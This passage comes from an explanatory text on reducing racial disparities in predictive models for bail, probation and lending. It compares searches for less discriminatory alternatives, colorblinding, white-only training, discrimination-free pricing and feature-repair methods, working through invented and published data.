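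The closest evidence on race comes from hiring. Gillis and colleagues cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial discrimination in callbacks increased under rules that stop employers from asking job applicants about past felonies. A criminal record is correlated with race, so one might expect removing the question to help Black applicants.

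## Searching for substitutes that carry less race

Dropping a feature loses whatever it contributed to the predictions, so a modeller might try replacing it with something less closely tied to race. To test a substitute, the modeller builds a model with it and compares that model with the old one. Doing this many times is a search for a less discriminatory alternative, a term from American discrimination law for another model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Using the term doesn't imply that the law requires such a search.

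### How a search works

The modeller first chooses a measure of accuracy, a measure of the gap, and a tolerance, which is how much accuracy an alternative may lose and still be acceptable. The search then has four steps:

1. Divide the past cases into three sets, one for training models, one for comparing them and one for a final test.
2. Train many models on the first set, varying the features, the settings or the type of model.
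3. Using the second set, discard the models outside the tolerance and pick the one with the smallest gap from the rest.
4. Measure the accuracy and gap of that model on the third set.

The modeller needs race data to measure the gaps, but none of the models takes race as an input. Twenty possible features can form more than a million combinations, so a search usually covers only some of them.

### Equally accurate models with different gaps

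A search can succeed because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Among the 100 invented defendants, flagging everyone with a record is wrong about 15 people and leaves a gap of 50 percentage points between the shares of Black and white defendants flagged. Suppose the court also knows who has no working phone number, and flagging those people instead is wrong about 15 people too. The mistakes are now 10 Black defendants who miss court but aren't flagged and 5 white defendants who turn up but are flagged. This rule flags 60 percent of Black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants, which reduces the gap to 30 points.

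A model that made no mistakes would flag exactly the people who miss court, so its gap would equal the difference in base rates, 60 points. The fewer mistakes a model makes, the closer its gap has to be to 60 points. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) calculated in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that this rules out an equally accurate alternative with no gap only when the original model is already extremely accurate. But their calculation allows any way of sorting people, including ways that no real set of features could produce.

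They also ran searches on the Adult census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. They retrained each type of model with the same features on random samples of the training data, then picked the model with the smallest gap out of 100. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100 on new data. Utility is the true-positive rate minus a weighted false-positive rate, so higher is better.

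| Type of model | Change in gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 points | −0.011 |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 points | −0.019 |
| Random forest | −1.0 points | +0.012 |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees, improved on both measures. The logistic regression lost some utility, and the decision tree's loss was small enough to be due to chance. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, none of the searches reliably narrowed it.

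The random forest had the highest utility of the three types of model on both datasets, but also the largest gap. The choice of model type is therefore part of the search. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, recommends searching across model types as well as within one.

### When a small gap doesn't last

The smallest of many measured gaps is partly due to luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and chance typically shifts each measurement by one point. If those errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be about 7.5 points, but the same model's gap will be about 10 points on new people. Models tested on the same people share some of their errors, so the smallest measured gap usually understates the true gap by less.

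Gaps measured on the training data are even less reliable, because a flexible model can memorise individual cases. In an extreme example from Laufer and colleagues, a lender could approve everyone in its old records who repaid, along with everyone who has applied since. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no gap among the new applicants, but it is useless for lending. Requiring firms to report gaps on training data also invites manipulation, which some researchers call D-hacking.

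Comparing models on separate data helps, but it doesn't always identify the best one. In the random forest search, the chosen model had the smallest gap of the 100 on new data only 37 percent of the time. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that would have had a smaller gap in use. Laufer and colleagues argue that punishing firms for this may be a mistake.

A search also has no clear stopping point, because the next model might always be better. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the best model can take an impractical amount of computation, although someone with full information about the population could efficiently find one that is close to the best. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a procedure for showing that a firm has searched enough.

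### How lenders search

American lenders have years of experience with these searches, but most of it is confidential. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about lenders' practices. Most of those who described a search relied mainly on drop-one analysis, removing one feature at a time and retraining the model. A few described training thousands of models, keeping those within 1 or 2 percent of the best performance, and choosing the one with the smallest gap.

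With 20 features, drop-one search tests only 20 of the roughly one million possible combinations. Because it removes one feature at a time, if two features are similar, one always stays in the model and can replace the information lost with the other. Several interviewees said drop-one no longer works for complex models.

Lenders also disagree about how much performance loss to accept. Some accept none. One vendor had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another vendor asked why a lender that lets a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it can't accept the same loss to narrow a gap between groups. Even when a search finds an acceptable alternative, executives can decide that it isn't worth the cost.

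Many lenders keep race data away from the people who build their models because they fear that using it would count as discrimination. At one firm, modellers learned only that they had to change a model, and didn't see the test results they needed to work out how. Another firm gave its modellers a tool that estimates racial gaps without showing anyone's race, but limited how often they could run it. A lawyer there said that someone who ran it 150 times could be using race indirectly.

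Black and colleagues didn't interview anyone from smaller lenders, and some participants may have described their firms favourably. But the interviews suggest that when a lender says it found no acceptable alternative, this often means it tried removing features one by one under a very strict tolerance.

### A search at Upstart

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) is a rare public account of such a search that includes figures. Upstart, the lending company where Sharma works, agreed to let Relman Colfax, a law firm, monitor its model after two advocacy groups objected to its use of applicants' education. The monitors found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90 percent of the rate for white applicants, which was their threshold for looking for alternatives. They then tried many combinations of Upstart's existing features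 and adjusted the model's settings.

They based the tolerance on how much the current model's performance varied. On Upstart's confidential error scale, its average error typically shifted by about 10 points from one round of testing to another. The monitors therefore accepted any alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points higher. They discussed two candidates in detail:

| Compared with the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
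|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Loans taken up by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Model 2 improved approvals for Black applicants more than any other model within the tolerance, and it predicted default as well as the current model. Model 4 would have raised every group's approval rate to at least 90 percent of the comparison group's, but its error was too high for the monitors to recommend it. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's current predictions are correct, which favours the current model.

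The monitors also tested whether a difference in error would persist on later loans. They trained a simpler version of Upstart's model and an alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This suggests that some of the accuracy lost in a search for alternatives would have disappeared anyway as conditions changed. However, the monitors had used loans up to 2021 to decide which features to remove, so the 2019 loans weren't a fully independent test.

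Upstart updated its model before the search was finished, so the monitors recommended their method for future versions. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the company adopted nearly all of the monitors' recommendations but rejected the tolerance. Upstart wanted to test the difference between two models directly, on the same data. The monitors replied that even a real difference could be too small to matter in practice.

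Upstart has a good statistical point. If both models do worse on difficult sets of loans, each model's error could vary by 10 points while one was consistently 5 points worse than the other. The monitors' reply is also reasonable, but it would better support a tolerance based on what the extra errors cost. The monitors' tolerance shrinks with more testing. They calculated that with 15 rounds instead of 5, it would have been about 5 points, which Model 2 would only just have met. Relman Colfax warns that lenders who insist on exactly equal performance may rarely adopt an alternative.

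### New features to try

Upstart's monitors only rearranged features the company already had, but a search can also include new ones. Before the monitoring began, Upstart had switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income. Income also differs by race, so the company adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80 percent of students belonged to one racial group. After the adjustment, those colleges had the same average as the rest.

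Another candidate in lending is cash-flow data, such as the deposits, bills and overdrafts in an applicant's bank account. These can show that someone with little credit history pays rent on time and has money left at the end of the month. But income and savings also affect these records, so a lender would have to test how closely they track race, just as with the features they replace.

In criminal justice, the obvious feature to replace is criminal history, and one possible substitute is a person's current needs, such as treatment for drug use. In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) studied the scores of 34,794 people under federal supervision on a tool that helps probation officers decide whom to supervise most closely. In a sample that matched Black and white people on age, sex and type of offence, Black people averaged 7.4 points out of a possible 18 and white people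 averaged 6.2.

| Part of the tool | Maximum points | Share of the Black–white difference |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal history | 9 | 66% |
| Employment and education | 3 | 28% |
| Social networks, substance abuse and attitudes | 6 | about 6% |

Without the matching, the difference in scores was 1.9 points, and criminal history accounted for 73 percent of it.

A tool that used only the last row would have almost no score gap, but it would probably predict much worse. Criminal history was a strong predictor of rearrest, and the other parts were weaker but still added information. When Skeem and Lowenkamp predicted arrests for violence, each point for criminal history raised the odds by 48 percent, and each point for the other parts combined raised them by 18 percent.

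Unlike criminal history, needs such as employment can also change. Among high-risk people, 79 percent were unemployed at their first assessment and 49 percent at their second. A tool that gives more weight to employment lets people lower their scores by finding work, but employment accounts for much of the racial difference that criminal history doesn't explain.

Replacing criminal history might also make scores less accurate for each race. Criminal history was the only part of the tool on which the same score meant about the same chance of rearrest for Black and white people. On the other parts, scores tended to overstate white people's risk relative to Black people's. Skeem and Lowenkamp suggested giving less weight to criminal history and more to features with smaller racial differences, but said it was still unclear whether this would work.

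### Preferring the model with the weakest proxies

So far the search has aimed for the smallest gap. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes instead that a decision-maker choosing between equally accurate models should use the one with the weakest total proxy power, meaning the one whose features stand in least for race or another protected characteristic. The decision-maker should also remove any proxy that can be dropped without reducing accuracy. When models are nearly equal in accuracy, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could set limits on proxy power as they learn more about particular features.

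Searching for substitutes would stop a lender from using a postcode when something less tied to race predicts risk just as well. But the lender would have to test all the features together to measure how strongly they act as a proxy for race in total.

The model with the weakest proxies may not have the smallest gap, either. Suppose one feature raises Black defendants' average score by 5 points relative to white defendants', and another lowers it by 5. Both carry race, but the gap is zero. If the second feature adds nothing to accuracy, Fagan's test favours dropping it, which opens a gap of 5 points. The test is therefore better suited to someone who objects to using proxies than to someone who objects to unequal scores.

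Fagan illustrates the idea with a bank that can't lawfully use marital status. The bank predicts default perfectly from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts, but only because these indicate divorce. Fagan imagines replacing both with military service, which has no relation to marital status and predicts default just as well. He concedes that this is unlikely, but it is impossible in his example, because marital status already accounts for all the variation in default risk.

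### How well a perfect substitute could predict

The same reasoning puts a ceiling on any substitute that has no correlation with race. Let Y be the outcome and Z be race, both rescaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The outcome can then be split into a part that follows race and a remainder, E, that has a variance of one and no correlation with race:

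Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) × E

A feature X that is uncorrelated with race can predict only the remainder, so:

Corr(X, Y) = √(1 − ρ²) × Corr(X, E) ≤ √(1 − ρ²)

The last step holds because no correlation can exceed 1. In Fagan's example, with marital status in place of race, ρ is 1 and the ceiling is zero.

Among the 100 invented defendants, the correlation between race and missing court is 0.6, so a feature uncorrelated with race can have a correlation with missing court of at most √(1 − 0.36), or 0.8. The record's correlation is 0.70, so even in this exaggerated example, such a feature could in theory predict better than the record does.

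A feature that reached 0.8, however, would have to take a different value for each combination of race and outcome, so anyone who knew its value would know the defendant's race. Its correlation with race would be zero only because the differences averaged out. A feature with the same distribution of values in both groups could reach only about 0.63, which is worse than the record.

Real data usually leave much more room. For two groups and an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the correlation is:

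ρ = (difference in base rates) × √[π(1 − π) / (b(1 − b))]

Here π is the share of people who are Black and b is the overall base rate. In Yang and Dobbie's New York data, the base rates are about 16 percent for Black men and 10 percent for white men, and about 76 percent of the cases involve Black men. That makes b about 14.6 percent and ρ about 0.07, so the ceiling is 0.997. The Black base rate is about 1.6 times the white one, but race is still a weak predictor of which individuals will have the event, because most men of both races don't.

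The federal data are similar. Skeem and Lowenkamp found a correlation of 0.07 between race and any new arrest, and 0.05 between race and an arrest for violence. Mathematically, a feature uncorrelated with race could still have a correlation above 0.99 with either outcome, far higher than the 0.21 between arrests for violence and criminal history, the tool's strongest predictor. But nobody has found such a feature, and a search can only choose among features that someone has thought to record.

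## Removing race from the model's weights

A modeller can keep every feature and change its weight, instead of dropping or replacing features. The aim is to remove each feature's effect as a proxy for race while keeping what it predicts among people of the same race.

### Where the extra weight comes from

When a modeller drops a feature, the weights on related features change, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. The proxy effect is the case where the modeller drops race:

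New weight = β + γ × α

Here β and γ are the weights of the record and of race when the regression includes both, with race entered as 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white ones. The term α is the Black share of people with a record minus the Black share of people without one. Among the 100 invented defendants, those shares are 72.7 and 22.2 percent, so α is 0.505. Multiplying α by γ, which is 0.330, gives roughly 0.17. The record's weight rises by that amount, from 0.541 to 0.707, when race is left out of the regression.

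The proxy effect disappears if race adds nothing to the prediction, even when the feature is closely tied to race. The formula is ordinary algebra, so it holds whether or not having a record causes anyone to miss court.

With several features, α comes from a single regression that predicts race from all of them. In the New York data, race's weight is 3.5 percentage points, and the published weights imply that a man with a drunk-driving charge is about 23 percentage points less likely to be Black than a man without one whose other features are the same. The product of these two numbers, −0.8 points, is how much the charge's weight changed when Yang and Dobbie left race out.

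### Colorblinding

If leaving race out causes the problem, the modeller can put it back while estimating the weights. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor devised a way to do this without scoring anyone by race, and Yang and Dobbie call it colorblinding. The modeller first fits the model with race included, which gives the record its clean weight of 0.541. When scoring people, the modeller then enters the same value of race for everyone, the average in the data. Half of the invented defendants are Black, so the formula is:

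Score = 0.038 + 0.541 × record + 0.330 × 0.5

Everyone with a record gets 74.3 percent and everyone without one gets 20.3 percent, compared with 81.8 and 11.1 percent when the modeller omits race. Entering the average value for race keeps the average score at the correct 50 percent. A court using the model never needs to know a defendant's race, but the modeller does, and lawyers disagree about whether American law allows even the modeller to use it.

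The legal scholar Talia Gillis objects that the method breaks down in machine learning. She used lasso regression, which selects features automatically, and found that it kept race as a feature in some training samples and dropped it in others. The correction then depends on which sample the modeller drew. Yang and Dobbie reply that the modeller can take race out of each feature before training, but this is a different correction with its own problems.

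### Training on white people only

Colorblinding gives a record the same weight for everyone, which is 54.1 in the example. This is an average of two different effects, since having a record raises the risk of missing court by 66.7 points among white defendants and 37.5 points among Black defendants. Yang and Dobbie's second method, minorities-as-whites, estimates the weights from white defendants alone and applies them to everyone. In the example, defendants with a record then get a score of 66.7 percent and those without one get zero.

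White people may be the better baseline because their records may be more accurate. If police arrest Black people for things they ignore in white people, arrests should track later behaviour more closely in the white data. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that a modeller could use Black people as the baseline instead. In the example, this would cut the score gap to 19 points, compared with 33 under minorities-as-whites, but raise the Brier score to 0.196. The choice depends on whose data the modeller believes are better.

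Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, tried white-only training on 300,000 people arraigned in a large metropolitan area between 2007 and 2015. They wanted a tool that enough of the people involved could accept, and thought critics of white privilege might accept one that treated everybody as white. Their model predicted whether each person would have no new arrest, an arrest for a nonviolent crime or one for a violent crime. They left out race and gender, along with juvenile arrests and arrests for minor offences, where police have the most discretion.

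An ordinary model trained on everyone predicted a violent arrest for 12 percent of Black people and 12 percent of white people. Training only on white people raised the figure to 16 percent for Black people and lowered it to 9 percent for white people, so this attempt to remove race seems to have created a gap.

However, the ordinary model's results look wrong. They show actual violent arrest rates of 10.1 percent for white people and 10.4 percent for Black people, while the same paper gives the rates in the full data as 7 and 11 percent. Chance can't explain a three-point difference among 48,000 white people, so Berk and Elzarka may have divided those results by race incorrectly. The actual arrest rates in the white-trained model's results do match the full data. That model predicted violent arrests for 16 percent of Black people when 11 percent had one, and for 9 percent of white people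 when 7 percent did.

Berk and Elzarka conclude that any remaining unfairness must come from the data, because the model treated everyone as white. This doesn't follow, because if a feature predicts differently for Black people, applying the weight learned for white people to them causes errors that come from the modeller's choice of weights.

### Averaging over race

Insurers in the European Union face a similar problem because the rules forbid them to base prices on a customer's sex, directly or indirectly, as Lindholm, Richman and colleagues explain in *Insurance Pricing* (2023). Their earlier *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing* (2022) proposes a formula for such cases. The formula adjusts a model's predictions instead of its weights, so it works with models that have no simple weights to clean.

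Applied to race, the method starts with a race-aware model that gives a predicted risk for each race at every combination of features. The two formulas below differ only in how they average those predictions:

Race-blind score = Σ (risk for each race, given the features) × (that race's share of people with those features)

Discrimination-free score = Σ (risk for each race, given the features) × (that race's share of the population)

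Among defendants with a record, the risk is 66.7 percent for white people and 87.5 percent for Black people. Because 73 percent of those with a record are Black, the race-blind score is 81.8 percent, close to the Black figure. In effect, the record serves as a proxy for race. The discrimination-free score weights the white and Black risks equally for everyone, because the population is evenly split. This gives 77.1 percent with a record and 25 percent without one.

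In a linear model with a single weight per feature, this average equals the colorblinding score. The two methods differ only if a feature predicts differently by race, as the record does here. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) points out that the discrimination-free price is also the same as the race-blind one if race adds nothing to what the other features explain about the outcome.

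Averaging can make the scores too high or too low overall. The discrimination-free scores in the example average 53.6 percent, although only 50 percent of defendants miss court. An insurer making the same error would collect about 7 percent more than it needed to cover claims. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) lets the modeller correct this by choosing a different population mix. Here, a mix of 39 percent Black and 61 percent white would bring the average to 50 percent, with a score gap of about 28 points.

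The method also requires predictions for people who may not exist. In the earlier housing example, everyone's race can be determined from whether they rent or own and whether they live east or west of the river. No white person rents in the east, so the modeller would have to guess such a person's risk.

### Why most of the gap stays

The table compares the methods on the invented defendants.

| Method | Score without a record | Score with a record | Score gap | Brier score |
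|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race omitted | 11.1% | 81.8% | 35.4 points | 0.126 |
| Colorblinding | 20.3% | 74.3% | 27.0 points | 0.133 |
| Minorities-as-whites | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3 points | 0.144 |
| Discrimination-free, even mix | 25.0% | 77.1% | 26.0 points | 0.136 |

With only one feature, the score gap is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference in how common the feature is in each group. Eighty percent of Black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants have a record, so the gap is always half the record's weight. Colorblinding removes the influence of race from the weight but doesn't change who has a record. The gap would close only if the weight were zero, which amounts to dropping the feature.

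In a linear model, it is possible to calculate exactly how much of the gap colorblinding removes:

Reduction in gap = γ × (share of the variation in race that the features account for)

A model without race replaces each person's race with an estimate based on their features. The better the features predict race, the further apart the average estimates are for Black and white people, and the more of race's own weight ends up in the gap. In the example, the record accounts for 25 percent of the variation in race, so colorblinding removes a quarter of 33.0 points, or 8.3 points.

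In the New York data, γ is 3.5 points and the eleven features account for 8.5 percent of the variation in race. Colorblinding can therefore narrow the gap in average scores by only about 0.3 points. Yang and Dobbie's published weights and averages give a gap of roughly 2.4 points before colorblinding and 2.1 after.

Removing race from the weights also moves each group's average score further from its base rate. In the example, 20 percent of white defendants miss court, but their average score after colorblinding is 36.5 percent. For Black defendants, the figures are 80 percent and 63.5 percent. Someone who wants each group's scores to match its outcomes will consider this a step backwards.

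### The New York release simulations

Yang and Dobbie tested both their methods on the 264,379 New York cases. They scored every defendant with each model, then assumed that the court released the lowest-scoring 50, 70 or 90 percent. The first table shows the percentage of released defendants who were Black. Of all defendants in the data, 76 percent were Black.

| Share released | Race used | Race omitted | Colorblinding | Minorities-as-whites |
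|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63.6 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| 70% | 69.0 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 71.8 |
| 90% | 73.8 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 74.5 |

The second shows the percentage of released defendants who missed court.

| Share released | Race used | Race omitted | Colorblinding | Minorities-as-whites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.35 | 8.38 | 8.40 | 8.42 |
| 70% | 10.13 | 10.20 | 10.23 | 10.29 |
| 90% | 12.58 | 12.61 | 12.60 | 12.90 |

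Most of the change comes from no longer scoring people by race. At 50 percent release, that raises the Black share of released defendants by 5.9 points, and colorblinding adds only 0.9 more. Under the model that uses race, 42 percent of Black defendants and 75 percent of white defendants are released. Omitting race changes these rates to 46 and 63 percent, and colorblinding changes them to 46 and 61 percent. The gap in release rates shrinks from 33 points to 17 and then to 15.

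Missed hearings increase very little in most of these simulations. Race and the eleven features together account for only 4.5 percent of the variation in who misses court, so a slightly different ranking of defendants has little effect. The exception is minorities-as-whites at 90 percent release, which raises the missed-court rate by 0.29 points. Its weights differ much more from those of the other methods. Ten extra years of age lower predicted risk by 1.2 points instead of 2.6, and a property charge raises it by 2.6 points instead of lowering it by 1.3. At 70 percent release, minorities-as-whites frees very slightly fewer Black defendants than omitting race does.

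Yang and Dobbie calculate that, at 50 percent release, colorblinding would have freed 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years than a model that omits race, with 76 more missed court dates. These totals appear to be twice what their percentages imply. They match the percentage differences multiplied by all 379,048 cases that had a bail hearing. If a court released half of those defendants, colorblinding would free only about 1,740 more Black defendants, with around 40 more missed court dates. It would also free about 1,740 fewer white defendants, because the simulation fixes the total number released.

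The results are similar when the models predict rearrest instead, although minorities-as-whites then frees more than twice as many additional Black defendants as colorblinding does. All these simulations include only men whom judges had released, about 85 percent of those with a bail hearing. Nobody knows how many of the others would have missed court, and a model trained on released men could be inaccurate for them.

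### Equal treatment and unequal records

Yang and Dobbie wanted two people who differ only in race to get the same score, with no proxy effects. They weren't trying to equalise average scores or release rates, and they regard whatever gap remains as warranted. They say they know of no definition of algorithmic fairness that requires equal predictions by race, but demographic parity does.

*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) supports their broader point. It describes a model in which the permitted features fully explain the risk, so the protected characteristic adds nothing. The model's prices involve no proxy discrimination, yet they fail the three most common tests of fairness between groups. A gap between groups therefore doesn't prove that a model treats similar people differently.

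The defence is much weaker if the features are mismeasured. Suppose police arrest a Black man for something they would have let a white man do. The two men have behaved identically, but only one has a record, so colorblinding gives the Black man a score of 74 percent and the white man 20 percent. The method treats people with the same record alike, but not necessarily people who have done the same things.

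Training only on white people's data can make this worse. In the New Orleans example, where police arrest Black men for trivial things, a white-only model would assign a 60 percent risk to every man with three past arrests. The true risk for the Black men is 30 percent, and the model that omitted race gave them 36 percent. The white data may accurately reflect how arrests relate to risk for white men, but the model applies that relationship to arrests that police made for other reasons.

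Yang and Dobbie accept that mismeasured records are a problem but say they know of no systematic way to correct them. They also know of no government that adjusts what a conviction means according to the offender's race. They think the only real solution is to understand where the errors come from and find features without them.

After training the model on white people, Berk and Elzarka tried replacing each Black person's counts of serious past arrests with their square roots, so that nine arrests became three. The share of Black people predicted to be arrested for a violent crime rose from 16 to 21 percent. Halving the counts and treating a single arrest as none didn't help either. Berk and Elzarka suggest that biased arrest records may not be the source of the unfairness, but this is a poor test of that idea because they chose the discounts without evidence of how inflated the counts were.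 They also suspect that the square roots failed because the model had been trained on ordinary counts.

They narrowed the gap another way, by giving violent arrests less importance when they trained the model. It then predicted a violent arrest for 5 percent of Black people and 3 percent of white people. But it missed over 90 percent of the violent arrests in each group, up from 72 percent for Black people and 77 percent for white people. Much of the gap disappeared because the model rarely predicted a violent arrest for anyone.

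### Cancelling the influence of a named proxy

A modeller who knows how a feature became distorted can make a more precise correction. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, show how to cancel the influence of one proxy that the modeller has singled out as unacceptable. Suppose the proxy is living in a heavily policed area, which raises the number of times a person has been arrested. Race affects where people live and may also affect arrests in other ways:

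Arrests = a × race + b × area + other causes

Score = w × arrests + v × area

Area is 1 for people in the heavily policed area and 0 for everyone else. Moving someone there would change their score by w × b through the extra arrests and by v directly. The two cancel if v is −w × b, which gives:

Score = w × (arrests − b × area)

If living in the area adds two arrests, the model subtracts two from each resident's arrest count. This works only if the area remains an input. A modeller worried about proxies might drop it, but that would leave the two extra arrests in the score.

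Finding b takes more than comparing average arrests in the two places. Suppose the heavily policed area is 80 percent Black and the rest of the city is 20 percent Black, and that being Black adds one arrest for reasons unrelated to the area. Average arrests then differ by 2.6, of which the area causes 2 and the difference in racial makeup accounts for 0.6, so subtracting 2.6 would overcorrect. Kilbertus and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison, which works only if race doesn't affect both where people live and, by other routes, how often police arrest them.

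The correction leaves those other routes unchanged. A stricter version treats every influence of race as suspect unless it passes through a feature the modeller considers legitimate. Kilbertus and colleagues use the example of Berkeley admissions, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. Someone who considers the choice of department legitimate would keep that influence and remove the rest. But removing only the rest generally requires the protected characteristic as an input during scoring, which colorblinding avoids.

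Both versions depend on knowing what causes what. In a paper without experiments, Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two different causal stories can produce identical data, even though a prediction discriminates in one and not in the other. A later thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021), develops ways to measure how unfair a supposedly fair model becomes when the causal story omits an unmeasured cause. If heavy policing adds one arrest and the modeller subtracts two, residents of that area get risk scores that are too low, and everyone else looks riskier by comparison.

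## Removing race from the feature values

Colorblinding leaves most of the score gap in place because it doesn't change who has a record. To narrow the gap further, a modeller can change the feature values so that they no longer differ by race. The simplest method equalises each feature's average across groups, while the most ambitious methods are meant to remove everything any model could use to infer a person's race.

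### Subtracting each group's average

Residualising means subtracting from a feature the part that race predicts. It takes three steps:

1. Calculate the feature's average in each racial group.
2. Subtract the group's average from the value of each person in it. The difference is called a residual.
3. Train the model on the residuals, and calculate a residual in the same way for each new person.

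For the 100 invented defendants, let a record count as 1 and no record as 0. The average is 0.8 for Black defendants and 0.3 for white defendants, so a record leaves a residual of 0.2 for a Black defendant and 0.7 for a white one. A linear regression on the residuals gives:

Score = 0.5 + 0.541 × (record − average for the person's own race)

| Group | Residual | Score | Share who miss court |
|---|---|---|---|
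| White, with a record | 0.7 | 88% | 67% |
| White, no record | −0.3 | 34% | 0% |
| Black, with a record | 0.2 | 61% | 87.5% |
| Black, no record | −0.8 | 7% | 50% |

Black and white defendants now have the same average score, 50 percent, so the score gap is zero. Residualising gives the record the same weight as colorblinding does, and differs only in subtracting 13.5 points from every Black defendant's score and adding 13.5 to every white defendant's.

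In effect, the model now ranks people within their own race. A record is less common among white defendants, so having one puts a white defendant's score further above average than a Black defendant's. Black defendants without a record get the lowest score, 7 percent, although half of them miss court, while white defendants without a record, none of whom miss court, get 34 percent. The Brier score worsens from 0.126 to 0.196, more than halfway to the 0.25 of a model that gives everyone 50 percent. It worsens for both races, from 0.08 to 0.16 for white defendants and from 0.17 to 0.23 for Black defendants.

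The court also has to know a defendant's race to calculate the score. Two people who both have a record get scores 27 points apart if their races differ. A method meant to remove race therefore uses it openly for every person scored, which is legally riskier than leaving it out.

Equal averages don't guarantee equal decisions, either. A cut-off at 50 percent flags the same 55 people as before: 80 percent of Black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants. A cut-off at 70 percent flags only white defendants.

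A more flexible model could completely undo the repair. Each of the four residuals belongs to people of only one race, so the residual reveals the defendant's race. A decision tree, which sorts people by ranges of a feature, could put each residual on its own branch and predict the rates in the last column, with a gap of 60 points. The residuals have no correlation with race, but they carry one bit of information about it, compared with 0.19 bits for the original record.

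### Matching whole distributions

A stronger repair gives every group the same distribution of values, not just the same average. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed doing this with quantiles:

1. Find each person's percentile within their own group.
2. Look up the value at that percentile in every group, and take the median. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
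3. Replace the person's value with that median.

In an invented example, women average 550 on a test with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman who scores 750 and a man who scores 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get a repaired score of 625. The order of people within each group stays the same. A Texas law that admits the top tenth of every high school class to the state university similarly compares students with others at their own school.

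A modeller who finds a full repair too costly can move each value only part of the way:

Repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × target value

When λ is 0, nothing changes, and when it is 1, the repair is complete. When λ is 0.5, the woman's score falls to about 688 and the man's rises to about 563.

In tests, a full repair reduced accuracy by widely varying amounts. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy by averaging the share of correct predictions across the two possible outcomes. Repairing the Adult census records for gender lowered this measure from about 74 to 72 percent. Repairing a set of German credit records for age lowered it from about 72 to 50 percent, the same as guessing. Feldman and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the data. Repairing the Adult records for both race and gender lowered accuracy about as much as the more damaging of the two repairs did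 alone, perhaps because each subgroup was still large.

Quantile repair needs a feature with many ordered values, such as age or income. It does not help with a yes-or-no feature, as Johndrow and Lum (2017) point out in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*. The method has to turn every "yes" into one value and every "no" into another. For whether a defendant has a record, Black defendants in the invented data would still have the value that means "yes" far more often than white defendants.

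### Repairing the features together

Features repaired one at a time can still reveal race when combined. In the earlier housing example, renting and location each have the same distribution in both groups, so quantile repair would leave both unchanged, even though together they identify everyone's race.

Johndrow and Lum adjust the features in sequence to remove such combinations:

1. Adjust one feature, such as age, so that its distribution is the same for every race.
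2. Model how the next feature, such as the number of prior offences, depends on race and adjusted age.
3. Use that model to find each person's percentile among people of the same race and adjusted age, and replace their value with the one at that percentile in the whole population.
4. Repeat for each remaining feature, taking into account race and all the features already adjusted.

If the models in these steps are correct, no combination of the adjusted features contains any information about race. But the procedure can make a feature useless. In the housing example, every Black renter lives in the east and every white renter in the west, so location adds no information beyond race and renting, and the procedure replaces it with a random value.

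The method uses random draws to adjust counts and yes-or-no features. Of the invented defendants, 55 percent have a record. To give both races that rate, the method assigns a record to an average of 12.5 of the 35 white defendants without one and removes it from an average of 12.5 of the 40 Black defendants with one. A model trained on the adjusted data then scores people at 62 percent if that data shows a record and 35 percent if it doesn't. Both races have the same mix of scores, but a random draw decides which score a white defendant without a record gets.

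To reduce the role of chance, Johndrow and Lum create 50 adjusted datasets and average each person's predictions. In the invented data, averaging brings back part of the problem. The average prediction is about 62 percent for white defendants with a record and 45 percent for those without one, compared with 54 and 35 percent for Black defendants. The two groups have the same average prediction overall, but a cut-off at 50 percent again flags 30 percent of white defendants and 80 percent of Black defendants. The Brier score is 0.22, worse than after residualising. The problem should be smaller with several features that take many values.

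### Recidivism predictions in Broward County

Johndrow and Lum tested their method on the Florida data that ProPublica collected for its investigation of COMPAS. They used a random forest to predict rearrest within two years from age, sex and four counts of past offences. Without the adjustment, many more Black than white people had predicted risks above 50 percent, but the adjustment made the two groups' distributions of scores almost identical.

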